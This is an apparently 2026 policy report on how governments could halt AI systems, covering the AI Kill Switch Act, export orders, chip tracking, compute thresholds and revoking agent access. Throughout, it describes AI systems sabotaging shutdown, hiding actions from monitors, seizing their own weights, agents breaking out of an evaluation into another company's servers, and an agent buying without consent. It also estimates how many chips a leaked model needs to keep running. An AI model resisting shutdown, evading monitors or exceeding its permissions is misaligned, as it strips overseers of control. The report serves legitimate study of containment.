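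President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary federal testing framework. The director of the National Security Agency decides, with the help of classified tests, which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using the section that sets up the framework to create a compulsory licence or permit, so the company still decides whether to release the model.

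*Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Trump had postponed signing a similar order less than two weeks earlier because he feared it would weaken America's technological edge. A voluntary arrangement can still have some effect. For example, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request and limited access to a small group of vetted partners, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

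### The export order that took two models offline

Ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department showed that it could stop a model without a new statute. In a letter on 12 June, it told Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that the company would need a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, even someone who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company disabled both models for all users. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), described the extension of export controls to AI models and to access to them as unprecedented.

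According to Anthropic, the government was concerned that people had found ways around the models' safeguards. The concern was therefore misuse by people, not power-seeking by the models. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them. On 26 June it said the government would let it release Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations, and on 30 June it said Commerce had lifted the controls.

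Lawyers doubt that Commerce had the authority. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners everywhere. Commerce can treat the release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But someone who sends a question to Fable and reads the answer never sees the model's weights or code, and Commerce itself had classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department's best reply is that access gives away part of the technology, because a rival can send the model huge numbers of questions and use the answers to train its own, a technique called distillation. The essay argues against this because the same regulations do not treat releasing the compiled version of a program as releasing its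 source code, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from the compiled version.

A court might never decide the matter, since the order lasted only 18 days. A more practical weakness, when dealing with a power-seeking system, is that the order restricted only foreign customers. If Anthropic had been able to check every user's nationality, it could have kept both models running for Americans. An export order also does not cover a model that a company uses only internally, unless foreigners have access to it.

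### How the AI Kill Switch Act would work

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026. It would apply to an AI system only if training it required more than $100 million of computing power at market prices, the company offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A developer that gave away its model weights and earned little from hosting could fall outside the bill, although its model would be the hardest to recall.

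Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have to make rules requiring these companies to keep the technical means to stop a system, cut off its users or shut it down. DHS would consider a graduated scheme, in which a company might first slow the system, disable one of its abilities or switch customers to an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure.

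Four kinds of incident would count, if they happened outside structured testing:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It enters a "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

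Only one of these four triggers has a threshold for harm. The last is much wider than the definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It also depends on the system's goal, which the company and DHS might dispute. If the furniture retailer's agent ran on a covered model and rented forty extra servers to finish its forecast on time, the company could say that the agent was pursuing the goal it had been given. The same rental would be a loss-of-control scenario if the agent's goal was to have somewhere to keep running after Monday.

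After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could determine that an incident had occurred and order the company to take proportionate action, up to a complete shutdown. The company would have to obey as soon as practicable, tell its users as far as it could, and preserve the model weights and records. Preserving the weights helps investigators and lets the company restart a system that turns out to be harmless, but if the model is dangerous, someone must guard it.

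Suppose a company discovers on 1 March that its model has been hiding actions from a monitoring tool. It has until 16 March to report this. If DHS orders a shutdown on 17 March, the company has until 19 March to ask for reconsideration, and the order stays in force in the meantime. DHS must answer a request made on 19 March by 24 March, and if it doesn't, the request fails. The company also has until 16 May to challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington. A company shut down over a false alarm could therefore be offline for a week before anyone had to review the decision, and for longer if it needed a judge.

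Most violations would carry a penalty of up to $2 million a day, rising to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The higher penalty would be a strong deterrent to a company near the lower limit, which earns $500 million a year from its model, or about $1.4 million a day. But a company that earned more than about $7.3 billion a year from its model would lose more than $20 million in revenue for each day it obeyed, which is more than the maximum fine. The largest developers would probably be more concerned about a court order, which DHS could seek under the bill by asking the Attorney General to sue.

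On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. If that fails, he will have to reintroduce it, though from a stronger position, because his party won both chambers in November's elections and his colleagues have chosen him as chair of the House Democratic caucus.

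### Would the bill have applied to the Hugging Face attack?

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Supporters cited the attack as a reason to pass the bill, though it might not have applied to the attack. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill requires incidents to occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the intrusion began during an internal evaluation that encouraged models to look for advanced ways to break into systems. It also notes that the bill covers systems that companies offer to others, and OpenAI had not released the model.

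The second obstacle looks smaller than the first. The bill defines a covered technology by the price of the computing power used to develop it, whether or not the company has released it. OpenAI's existing products would presumably make it a covered company, so DHS could argue that an unreleased model of the same size was a covered technology belonging to a covered company.

The exclusion for testing is more difficult. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment, and an environment is hardly controlled if agents can reach another company's servers from it. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the whole episode, including the escape, took place during a structured test. Congress could remove the doubt by stating that the exclusion ends when a system affects computers outside the test.

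Even if the bill had applied, its 15-day deadline would have let OpenAI wait until 3 August to report the suspicious activity it noticed on 19 July. By then, the intrusion had been over for three weeks. The state laws require faster reports, at least in dangerous cases, but none gives an official the power to act on them.

### Other federal bills

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, also introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July. The bill is mainly about information. Companies that train the most capable models would have to publish details about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent organisations. Saxena reported in September that the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

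The main dispute is over state law. As introduced, the bill would stop states from adding new obligations on transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand, but she has not yet published a revised bill. Lieu says he would reject a law that barred states from exceeding federal standards. For emergencies, the result matters mostly because it decides which officials hear about an incident first, and how soon.

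The AI Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would require developers of advanced AI systems to take part in a federal testing programme before deploying them, with penalties of at least $1 million a day. It is closer to preventive action than the other bills, since a company could not sell an untested system even if nothing had gone wrong. The new Congress may reconsider all of these proposals, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own committees' authority over it.

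### China and the United Kingdom

China has gone further than most countries in planning for AI emergencies. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 covers AI security incidents, and *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China classifies them alongside natural disasters. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued an emergency response guide for companies that provide generative AI services, after publishing a draft in December 2024. The prominent Chinese scientists Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan had already signed an international statement in September 2024, along with other experts, calling on governments to establish institutions for AI emergencies.

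A national plan of this kind mainly settles which ministries and local governments take charge. The power to compel a company comes from legislation. China's Cybersecurity Law, for example, lets the State Council restrict network communications in a particular area to deal with a major public security incident. This would affect everyone in the area, so it is a poor substitute for the power to switch off one model. Chinese officials may need such a specific power less than American officials do, because Chinese companies are less able to resist informal instructions.

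The United Kingdom has no statute specifically for stopping an AI system. In a serious case, ministers would probably turn to the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which applies when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Damage to human welfare includes disruption to communications systems or to supplies of money, food or energy, so an AI system's attack on a power grid would qualify. Ministers could then make emergency regulations to ban an activity or to seize or destroy property.

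Ministers must believe that the need is urgent and that existing law is too slow or too weak. The regulations lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both Houses approve, and after 30 days in any case. These conditions suit a sudden disaster, but they would be harder to meet if a system had gained extensive access without yet doing any damage, because ministers would have to show that an emergency was at least about to occur.

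### What an emergency plan needs

A legal power is of little use if the official who holds it learns of the problem too late or does not know which measure to choose. The RAND study by Somani and colleagues recommends that governments and developers first agree on what loss of control is and on criteria for detecting it. Developers should write down who decides what as an incident gets worse, and rehearse the procedure regularly. Governments should consider compulsory reporting, protect whistleblowers, and track large computing resources.

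They also want quick, flexible containment measures and more research into them. Ordinary security tools such as firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough, and containment could fail if a system gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed. This is a reason to prefer early, limited powers to a drastic power that officials would use only as a last resort.

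SB 53 provides for reporting and employee protection, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut a system down. But there are still no shared criteria for escalation. The Kill Switch bill would require DHS to act in proportion to the incident, but it does not specify which incidents call for a slowdown and which for a shutdown. To fill this gap, Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control, based on how severe and how lasting it is, and Gruetzemacher proposes three classes of severity, matched to scenarios and responses. If DHS adopted either scheme in its rules, a company would at least know what to expect after a report.

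American planners identified the problem before the incidents of 2026. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) used loss of control as one of three scenarios to test whether the federal government could detect and respond to a fast-moving threat. In November 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, called the administration's AI Action Plan a "high-level blueprint" and found that it left questions about implementation and legal authority open (CNAS 2025). The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic seven months later suggests that officials had not resolved these questions.

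### The case for emergency powers, and the objections

The strongest reason to give officials a shutdown power is that a developer bears only part of the harm its system may cause, but loses all the revenue when the system stops. The developer will therefore tend to wait too long to stop it. Lieu, quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), says the law is needed to prevent "catastrophic harm". The requirement that companies keep a working off-switch is the easiest part of his bill to defend, because it helps even if the government never orders a shutdown.

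The June order illustrates the danger that officials could abuse a power to stop AI systems. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government published neither its order nor its reasons. Some observers suspected that the government had singled out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. The official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted the idea of extensive safety testing but objected to the government choosing a company's customers.

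This history also counts in favour of a statute. Even after losing two products, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process set out in law (statement reprinted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would improve on the June letter, because DHS would have to consult other departments, report to Congress and answer to a court. But the bill sets no deadline for that report, and does not state how strong the evidence must be for the Secretary to determine that an incident has occurred.

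Mistaken shutdowns are harder to guard against than abusive ones, since an honest official can order them. The bill's triggers are so wide that many alarms would concern systems that were not seeking power, and shutting those systems down would hurt the people who depend on them. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern for businesses that use a model in their daily work. If a hospital's scheduling system were stopped, a successful appeal a week later would not undo the disruption. The graduated scheme would avoid much of this harm, provided that DHS writes it into the rules and companies keep an earlier version of the model ready to take over.

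Broad triggers may also discourage companies from looking for problems in their models. The 15 days begin when a company becomes aware of an incident, and a company that reports one may lose its main product. A company that checks its models less carefully will find fewer incidents to report. The bill counts voluntary disclosure as a reason to lower a penalty, but this doesn't help a company that has found a worrying model without breaking the law. A promise that DHS would normally begin with the mildest effective measure might do more to encourage careful checks.

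The worry about competitiveness that delayed the June executive order applies most strongly to permanent duties such as licensing. An order to stop a model after an incident affects one company for a limited time, and the model can return if it proves harmless. But a government that feared losing a race with China might still hesitate to stop its leading developer for a month, and the company would cite the race in arguing against the order.

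### Would officials use these powers?

Intervention is optional under all of these laws. The Commission "may" request a recall, and the Secretary of Homeland Security "may" order a shutdown. Neither text determines what they would do if the evidence were incomplete and the company insisted that its model was safe.

Governments have differed in how readily they act. British ministers have had emergency powers under the Civil Contingencies Act for more than twenty years but did not use them even during the Covid-19 pandemic, when they relied on public health law instead. The Commerce Department, by contrast, used a private letter to withdraw two AI models worldwide, on legal grounds that many lawyers consider weak and over a danger that the developer called minor. In that case, the government's willingness to act mattered more than whether a suitable law existed.

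## Technical studies: denying computing power

Technical studies of how a government could stop an AI system usually begin with computing power, because officials can count chips and unplug them, whereas anyone can copy model weights and research ideas.

### Why chips are the first target

Developers train large models on thousands of specialised chips, many of them graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. A small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, as Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window*. Those factories depend on a handful of suppliers for fast memory and for the machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Most of the resulting computing power is in relatively few large data centres, which satellite images and electricity records can help to find.

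A government could act at any of these points, but in an emergency the data centre is the quickest. Withholding the printing machines would affect chip production only later, and a ban on new chips would not stop chips already running.

### Training a model and running one

A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, according to Barnett, but the finished model can run on only a few. A government trying to prevent the training of a dangerous model can therefore concentrate on the largest data centres, but once the model exists, it has to worry about any room with a few suitable servers.

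Ordering the developer to delete the model may not be enough. Ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many chips, as well as saved earlier versions, and outsiders cannot be sure the developer has erased them all. Limits on training are therefore mainly useful for preventive action. Denying compute to a system that is already seeking power is a form of containment, which is much harder.

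### The steps of a halt

Two proposals describe what halting dangerous AI development would require. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list the measures and grade how ready the technology is. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates an international halt to the most dangerous AI development. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "pause button" that would stop training runs above a set size.

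| Step | Main methods | Readiness in 2025, by the grades of Barnett and colleagues | In use by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate the chips | Shipping records, inspections, location checks built into chips | High for records and inspections, low for built-in checks | Nvidia's location software on more than 100,000 GPUs |
| Set a threshold | A limit on the calculations used in training | High | The EU AI Act attaches extra duties to large models but does not ban them |
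| Monitor use | Measurements at data centres, software, supervising hardware | High at data centres, low for the other two | Some checks on who rents chips, but no general monitoring of what they compute |
| Shut down | Cutting the power or disconnecting chips | High at data centres | Operators can do it, but no international agreement requires it |
| Verify abroad | Foreign inspectors, satellite images, electricity data | High for inspections of data centres | No international system for AI chips |

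A high grade means only that the necessary technology exists. Barnett and colleagues also give a high grade to shutting down chip factories in a way that rivals could verify, although this would be a huge political undertaking.

For the threshold, Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer a limit on computation to a limit on dangerous abilities, because tests can miss dangers that nobody has thought of. They mention 10²⁵ calculations as a possible ceiling for one training run, and 10²⁰ calculations per second as the speed at which a cluster of connected chips would attract scrutiny. Running at full speed, such a cluster would reach the ceiling in about 28 hours. A cluster with a hundredth of the speed could still reach it in less than four months, so a regulator has to track the total calculations in a training run as well as the speed of the cluster.

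A developer might also split a large run among several clusters that are each below the limit. One proposed remedy is to restrict the connections between chips, since training usually requires them to exchange data very quickly. But research at Google DeepMind has shown that developers can spread training over distant sites with about a hundredth of the bandwidth they previously needed. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that restricting connections is becoming less useful.

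They have more hope for offline licensing. A regulator would license each chip to perform a set number of calculations, and firmware (the basic software that controls the chip) would count them. At the limit, the chip would stop or slow down until its owner obtained a new licence, which could arrive on a physical device if the chip had no internet connection. Intel already sells processors with features that customers can activate later in a similar way. Al Ramiah and colleagues thought a firmware version might be ready within a year, but skilled attackers could tamper with it or forge licences. A more secure version would seal each chip in a tamper-proof box with a small supervising processor, and take several years to develop.

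The pause proposal would also require cloud firms to check the identity and purpose of customers who rent large amounts of compute, as banks do with account holders. Such checks would do little to stop the furniture retailer's agent, because it uses a real company's genuine account.

Verification abroad is harder for political reasons. Each state would have to convince its rivals that it had no hidden chips, including in military data centres that it does not want foreigners to see. As a last resort, states could shut down their chips and let foreign inspectors confirm that the chips were off, but this would also stop harmless uses. Barnett cites the American and Soviet nuclear inspections as a sign that rivals who distrust each other can accept intrusive checks.

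Barnett and colleagues suggest a simpler alternative, a moratorium on making new AI chips. They cite forecasts from 2025 that the supply of AI compute would grow a hundredfold by 2030. If those forecasts are right, about 99% of the computing power available in 2030 did not yet exist in 2025. Rivals could check fairly easily that a few enormous factories were idle, but each year the moratorium is delayed, more chips will already be in use.

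### Could governments lose the ability to act?

Barnett argues that they could, even if they later agreed that restraint was necessary. He lists fifteen developments, in four groups, that would make restraint harder. Chips could spread beyond the reach of tracking. Better methods could make training thresholds ineffective. Someone could train or release a dangerous model. Restraint could also become politically impossible, for example because the economy depended on AI or AI companies had too much influence.

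He judges five of the fifteen almost impossible to reverse: continued progress in algorithms, new and more efficient kinds of AI, the development of a dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of an autonomous one. He recommends that governments track chips, keep the supply chain concentrated, develop ways to monitor use, and require companies to report on their models' abilities. He recommends keeping open the option to halt AI development, but not halting it now.

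Much of the urgency comes from algorithmic progress. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose training a dangerous model now takes 100,000 chips. At the slower rate, it would take about 11,000 chips after two years and 100 after a little over six. At the faster rate, it would take fewer than 30 after two years. A treaty that would take three years to negotiate makes sense at the slower rate but could arrive too late at the faster one. The estimates describe past progress, and improvements found on huge clusters may not work equally well on small ones.

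Barnett also says that the spread of hardware might be effectively irreversible. But chips wear out, and a hidden data centre needs electricity, cooling and spare parts. If a few factories still made all the new chips, hidden stocks would fall further behind the best machines each year. That gap would help a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival. It wouldn't help much if AI becomes dangerous at a fixed level of ability, because more efficient algorithms may let old chips reach that level.

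Barnett argues for acting early because there would be no clear warning. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how capable a model will be before it is trained. This is a good argument for inexpensive measures such as a register of chips, which would be useful even if the danger proved smaller than he fears. It is less persuasive for his suggestion to sell fewer chips directly to small buyers and have them rent from the cloud instead. That would make chips easier to track, but it would also give a few cloud firms more power over everyone else, and he does not estimate how serious that drawback would be.

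### How many chips a leaked model needs

The weights of the leading open models, which anyone can download, take up about one terabyte, according to Barnett. One of Nvidia's H200 chips has 141 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them hold 1,128 gigabytes, which is enough for the weights but leaves little room for the data the model generates as it runs. Two servers with eight chips each would have ample memory and would together draw about 20 kilowatts, roughly as much as a public charging point for electric cars.

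Suppose the world has one million suitable chips. This is a deliberately low figure, since the US Commerce Department had by May 2026 approved the sale of nearly 880,000 to Chinese buyers alone. If authorities found and controlled most of them, the rest could still run many copies of the model:

| Share of chips under control | Chips left | Copies they could run at once |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100,000 | 6,250 |
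| 99% | 10,000 | 625 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 62 |
| 99.99% | 100 | 6 |

To stop even one copy from running, authorities would have to control all but fifteen of the million chips. If the world had ten million chips, the numbers in the last two columns would be ten times larger. Someone who compressed the weights would need fewer chips per copy, and someone willing to wait for slow answers could use ordinary computer memory.

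It is therefore unrealistic to deny a leaked model all computing power, but it may be possible to limit its scale. A system that needed 10,000 copies of itself to carry out a plan would need 160,000 chips, which would use more than 100 megawatts. Few data centres are that large, and their operators would notice a customer using all their capacity. The copies could spread over thousands of smaller sites, but they would have to break into those sites or pay for them, which would give cloud firms and their customers more chances to detect them. Denying compute works better against a system that needs to grow than against one that can do serious damage from two servers.

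### A test of enforcement: American chips in China

The United States has limited sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China since 2022. The controls are meant to slow a rival, not to contain an AI system, but they show how well a determined government can keep chips from someone who wants them.

The government's aims have changed. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, and the Commerce Department wrote the decision into its rules in January, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as linked to China's military. Lau and colleagues report that none of the approved chips had shipped by May and that Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to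 China.

Other chips have reached China without approval. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into the country (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He said Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them (The Straits Times, *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*). Earlier in the year, prosecutors charged senior employees of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling about $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers (The Vanguard USA, *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%*, 2026).

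Enforcement can move slowly, as the case of Megaspeed shows. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues cite New York Times reporting that Commerce Department agents investigated the company for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The Justice Department took over the case in late 2025. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, but it did not add Megaspeed to its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026.

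Prices suggest that the controls have had some effect. A rack of Nvidia's B300 chips costs about $600,000 abroad and about $2.8 million in China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026). If smuggling were easy, competition among smugglers would narrow the gap. But people keep trying because they can make a profit of up to $2.2 million a rack. The controls have made chips scarcer and more expensive in China without keeping them out, and a leaked model would need only a few.

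### The November rule on renting chips

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the October 2023 export rule covered chips destined "for an entity" based in China but did not expressly mention computing services. Data centres multiplied in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, partly to serve Chinese customers.

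The Commerce Department closed this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a company based in China or about twenty other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the limit applies to the combined total of linked data centres, and can include chips an operator installed earlier. A data centre's refusal to identify its customers counts as a warning sign. Operators that already exceed the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

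*BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites an estimate that the limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at the precision usual in training, so 750 of them would need at least five months to reach the pause proposal's ceiling of 10²⁵. Training runs typically achieve only 30–50% of that speed, so ten months or more is realistic. The limit is therefore fairly strict for training, but 750 H200 chips could run 46 copies of the terabyte model described above. The rule also depends on who owns the customer, so it would not stop an AI agent that rented chips through an American company's account.

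Its legal basis is disputed, like that of the June order against Anthropic, because it departs from Commerce's earlier guidance on cloud computing. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over rented computing power. Commerce now maintains that its 2023 rule always covered rentals. The bill has passed the House but not the Senate.

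Singh reports in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* that within days, without waiting for the courts, sellers of Nvidia chips were telling smaller cloud firms to drop all their Chinese customers, which is more than the rule requires. Losing its chip supply would put a cloud firm out of business, so a threat to withhold future deliveries can work quickly even when the law is unclear. The threat has less force against a firm that already has all the chips it wants.

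### Checking where a chip is

Nvidia has also begun to check where its chips are. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that on 30 November Nvidia started requiring newer cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software, which was optional when Nvidia introduced it, uses data from the servers and the delay in their communications to assess their location.

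The delay in a chip's reply limits how far away the chip can be, because a signal cannot travel faster than light and covers only about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If an operator declares that a chip is in Singapore but moves it to Guangzhou, about 2,600 kilometres away, the chip would take at least 26 milliseconds to answer a test message sent from a server in Singapore. A chip in the same city as the server could answer in one or two. The operator can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot shorten the signal's travel time.

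The method works only if the reply comes from the chip itself, so each chip needs a secret key that nobody can copy to another machine. An operator can also disconnect the chip, so Barnett wants always-on, tamper-resistant checks and chips that won't run without proof of their location. Nvidia's system, which covers more than 100,000 GPUs, is less strict. The company also plans physical inspections, but it has not announced penalties for customers who fail to comply, as TechRadar notes in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

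### The dispute over off-switches

Some policymakers want to go further and require remote off-switches in chips. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator accused Nvidia of already building such switches and extensive tracking into its chips (heise online, *Nvidia's response to China*). Nvidia denied this in a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* and argued that no chip should have an off-switch of this kind.

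Nvidia's main objection to an off-switch is that hackers could take it over. A single mechanism able to stop many chips would also be a single point of failure, and GPUs are used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic management. Nvidia cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993 with built-in access for the authorities. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and its backdoor reduced people's trust in the technology. Nvidia also compares an off-switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

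The danger from hackers is especially serious if the switch is meant to contain power-seeking AI. A system that is good at breaking into computers would have a strong reason to seize the switch, and could then disable the chips of the people trying to contain it. The point about medical scanners is easier to answer, since a law could be limited to chips in large data centres. Much of Nvidia's post is also about secret controls, whereas Al Ramiah and colleagues want anyone to be able to inspect the designs of their supervising hardware.

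Offline licensing would avoid some of these problems because it involves no remote command. Someone who stole the regulator's signing key could keep forbidden chips running but could not use it to stop anyone else's. But if an attack or a bureaucratic failure blocked renewals, compliant data centres would stop as their licences ran out.

Nvidia has a commercial interest in the dispute, since foreign customers may avoid chips that the US government could disable. Advocates of compute controls should also worry about this, because the controls depend on a concentrated supply of chips, and supply would become less concentrated if buyers turned to other manufacturers.

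Congress has so far been more interested in location checks. A bipartisan 2025 bill would require them, but not off-switches, for export-controlled chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). Experts told Reuters that a chip's location can be verified without weakening its security, The Decoder reports in *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*.

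Authorities don't need a built-in switch if they know where a chip is and its operator cooperates, because the operator can cut the power. A switch would matter most for smuggled chips and for owners who refuse to obey. Chips already sold would need a firmware update to add even the simplest form of licensing, and uncooperative owners would be the least likely to install it.

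## Technical studies: cutting off networks and data

Besides chips, an AI agent needs a network connection, accounts and data to affect anything outside the computer it runs on. These are often easier to take away than the chips. A customer can close an agent's account in minutes without knowing which data centre the model runs in. At the other extreme, a government might try to shut down the internet to stop a system that had spread around the world.

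### Taking away an agent's access

To shut its agent out on Saturday night, the furniture retailer would have to close every route the agent uses. ClawBeat's *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026), a summary of an article in the security publication The Hacker News, lists several. A user may have approved a link to a cloud service, given the agent a digital key, or saved passwords in a browser that the agent controls. An agent installed on an employee's computer can read whatever that employee can, including files, notes and email.

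Changing a password closes only some of these routes. Links the user approved earlier and keys the agent created while it had access may keep working until somebody revokes them separately. Revocation can't recover data the agent has already copied elsewhere. But it takes little effort and is easy to reverse, so the retailer can revoke access before finding out why the agent rented forty extra servers.

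Websites can block AI agents that they can recognise. ClawBeat reported that Amazon blocked Meta's Muse agent because it did not identify itself as a bot. Amazon had already sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of disguising a shopping agent as an ordinary customer's browser. An agent using a customer's own browser and login is hard to distinguish from the customer, and stricter checks also inconvenience people.

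### Limiting access in advance

Stix and colleagues recommend limiting access before anything goes wrong. Researchers disagree about which capabilities could lead to loss of control, and at what level, but an operator can decide what to connect a system to without settling that question. Their framework has three parts:

- The **deployment context** is the task together with the setting. An AI system that transliterates archive documents for an army is in a different context from one that helps the same army choose targets.
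- **Affordances** are the resources and opportunities available to the system, such as an internet connection or the ability to run code.
- **Permissions** are the actions that the system may take with them. An agent might be able to open a social media site and read it, for example, but have no permission to post.

The retailer's agent works in a low-stakes context, and its affordances include a cloud account and a payment card. The retailer could have let the agent keep both but limited its permission to ten servers, and the cloud firm would have refused any more. The agent then could not have obtained the forty extra servers, whatever its motive.

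Stix and colleagues would have the operator ask, for each affordance, whether the task requires it and what else it makes possible. Operators should follow the security principle of least privilege, granting only the permissions the task needs. They should also examine how a failure could spread to connected systems in every context. A failure is likely to do more harm in high-stakes contexts, which can arise in critical infrastructure, the military and AI research. Stix and colleagues would rule out a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons.

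A permission works only if something other than the agent enforces it. In one case mentioned by Stix and colleagues, a user asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find the cheapest option for a purchase, and it bought the item, although OpenAI had trained it to ask for consent first. If the payment system had required the user's approval, the purchase would have failed. Stix and colleagues classify such cases as "deviation", which is easy to contain and falls short of loss of control. They call loss of control "bounded" if it does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, and "strict" if it is permanent, as human extinction would be.

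Stix and colleagues do not expect these limits to hold forever. An agent with fewer permissions is less useful, so firms and governments will be tempted to grant more. A more capable system might also persuade people to widen its access, or find a way around the limits. They predict an eventual "state of vulnerability", in which a system has or could obtain enough access and ability to cause loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. Even an ordinary malfunction in a system with no hostile goals could be enough. The prediction comes from reasoning about possible futures, but recent bans on AI services show how quickly pressure to restore access can build.

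### How institutions have shut out AI services

In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that the company had no legal basis for training ChatGPT on such data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding an age check, clearer privacy information and a way to object to the use of personal data in training. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on the software platform GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks increased.

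In early 2025 several governments restricted the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, largely out of concern for users' data. Australia banned it from government devices indefinitely. South Korea stopped new downloads for about ten weeks, but people who already had the app could keep using it. These measures applied to the company's own service. DeepSeek had published its model weights, so anyone with suitable computers could still run the model, and American cloud firms were already offering it to customers.

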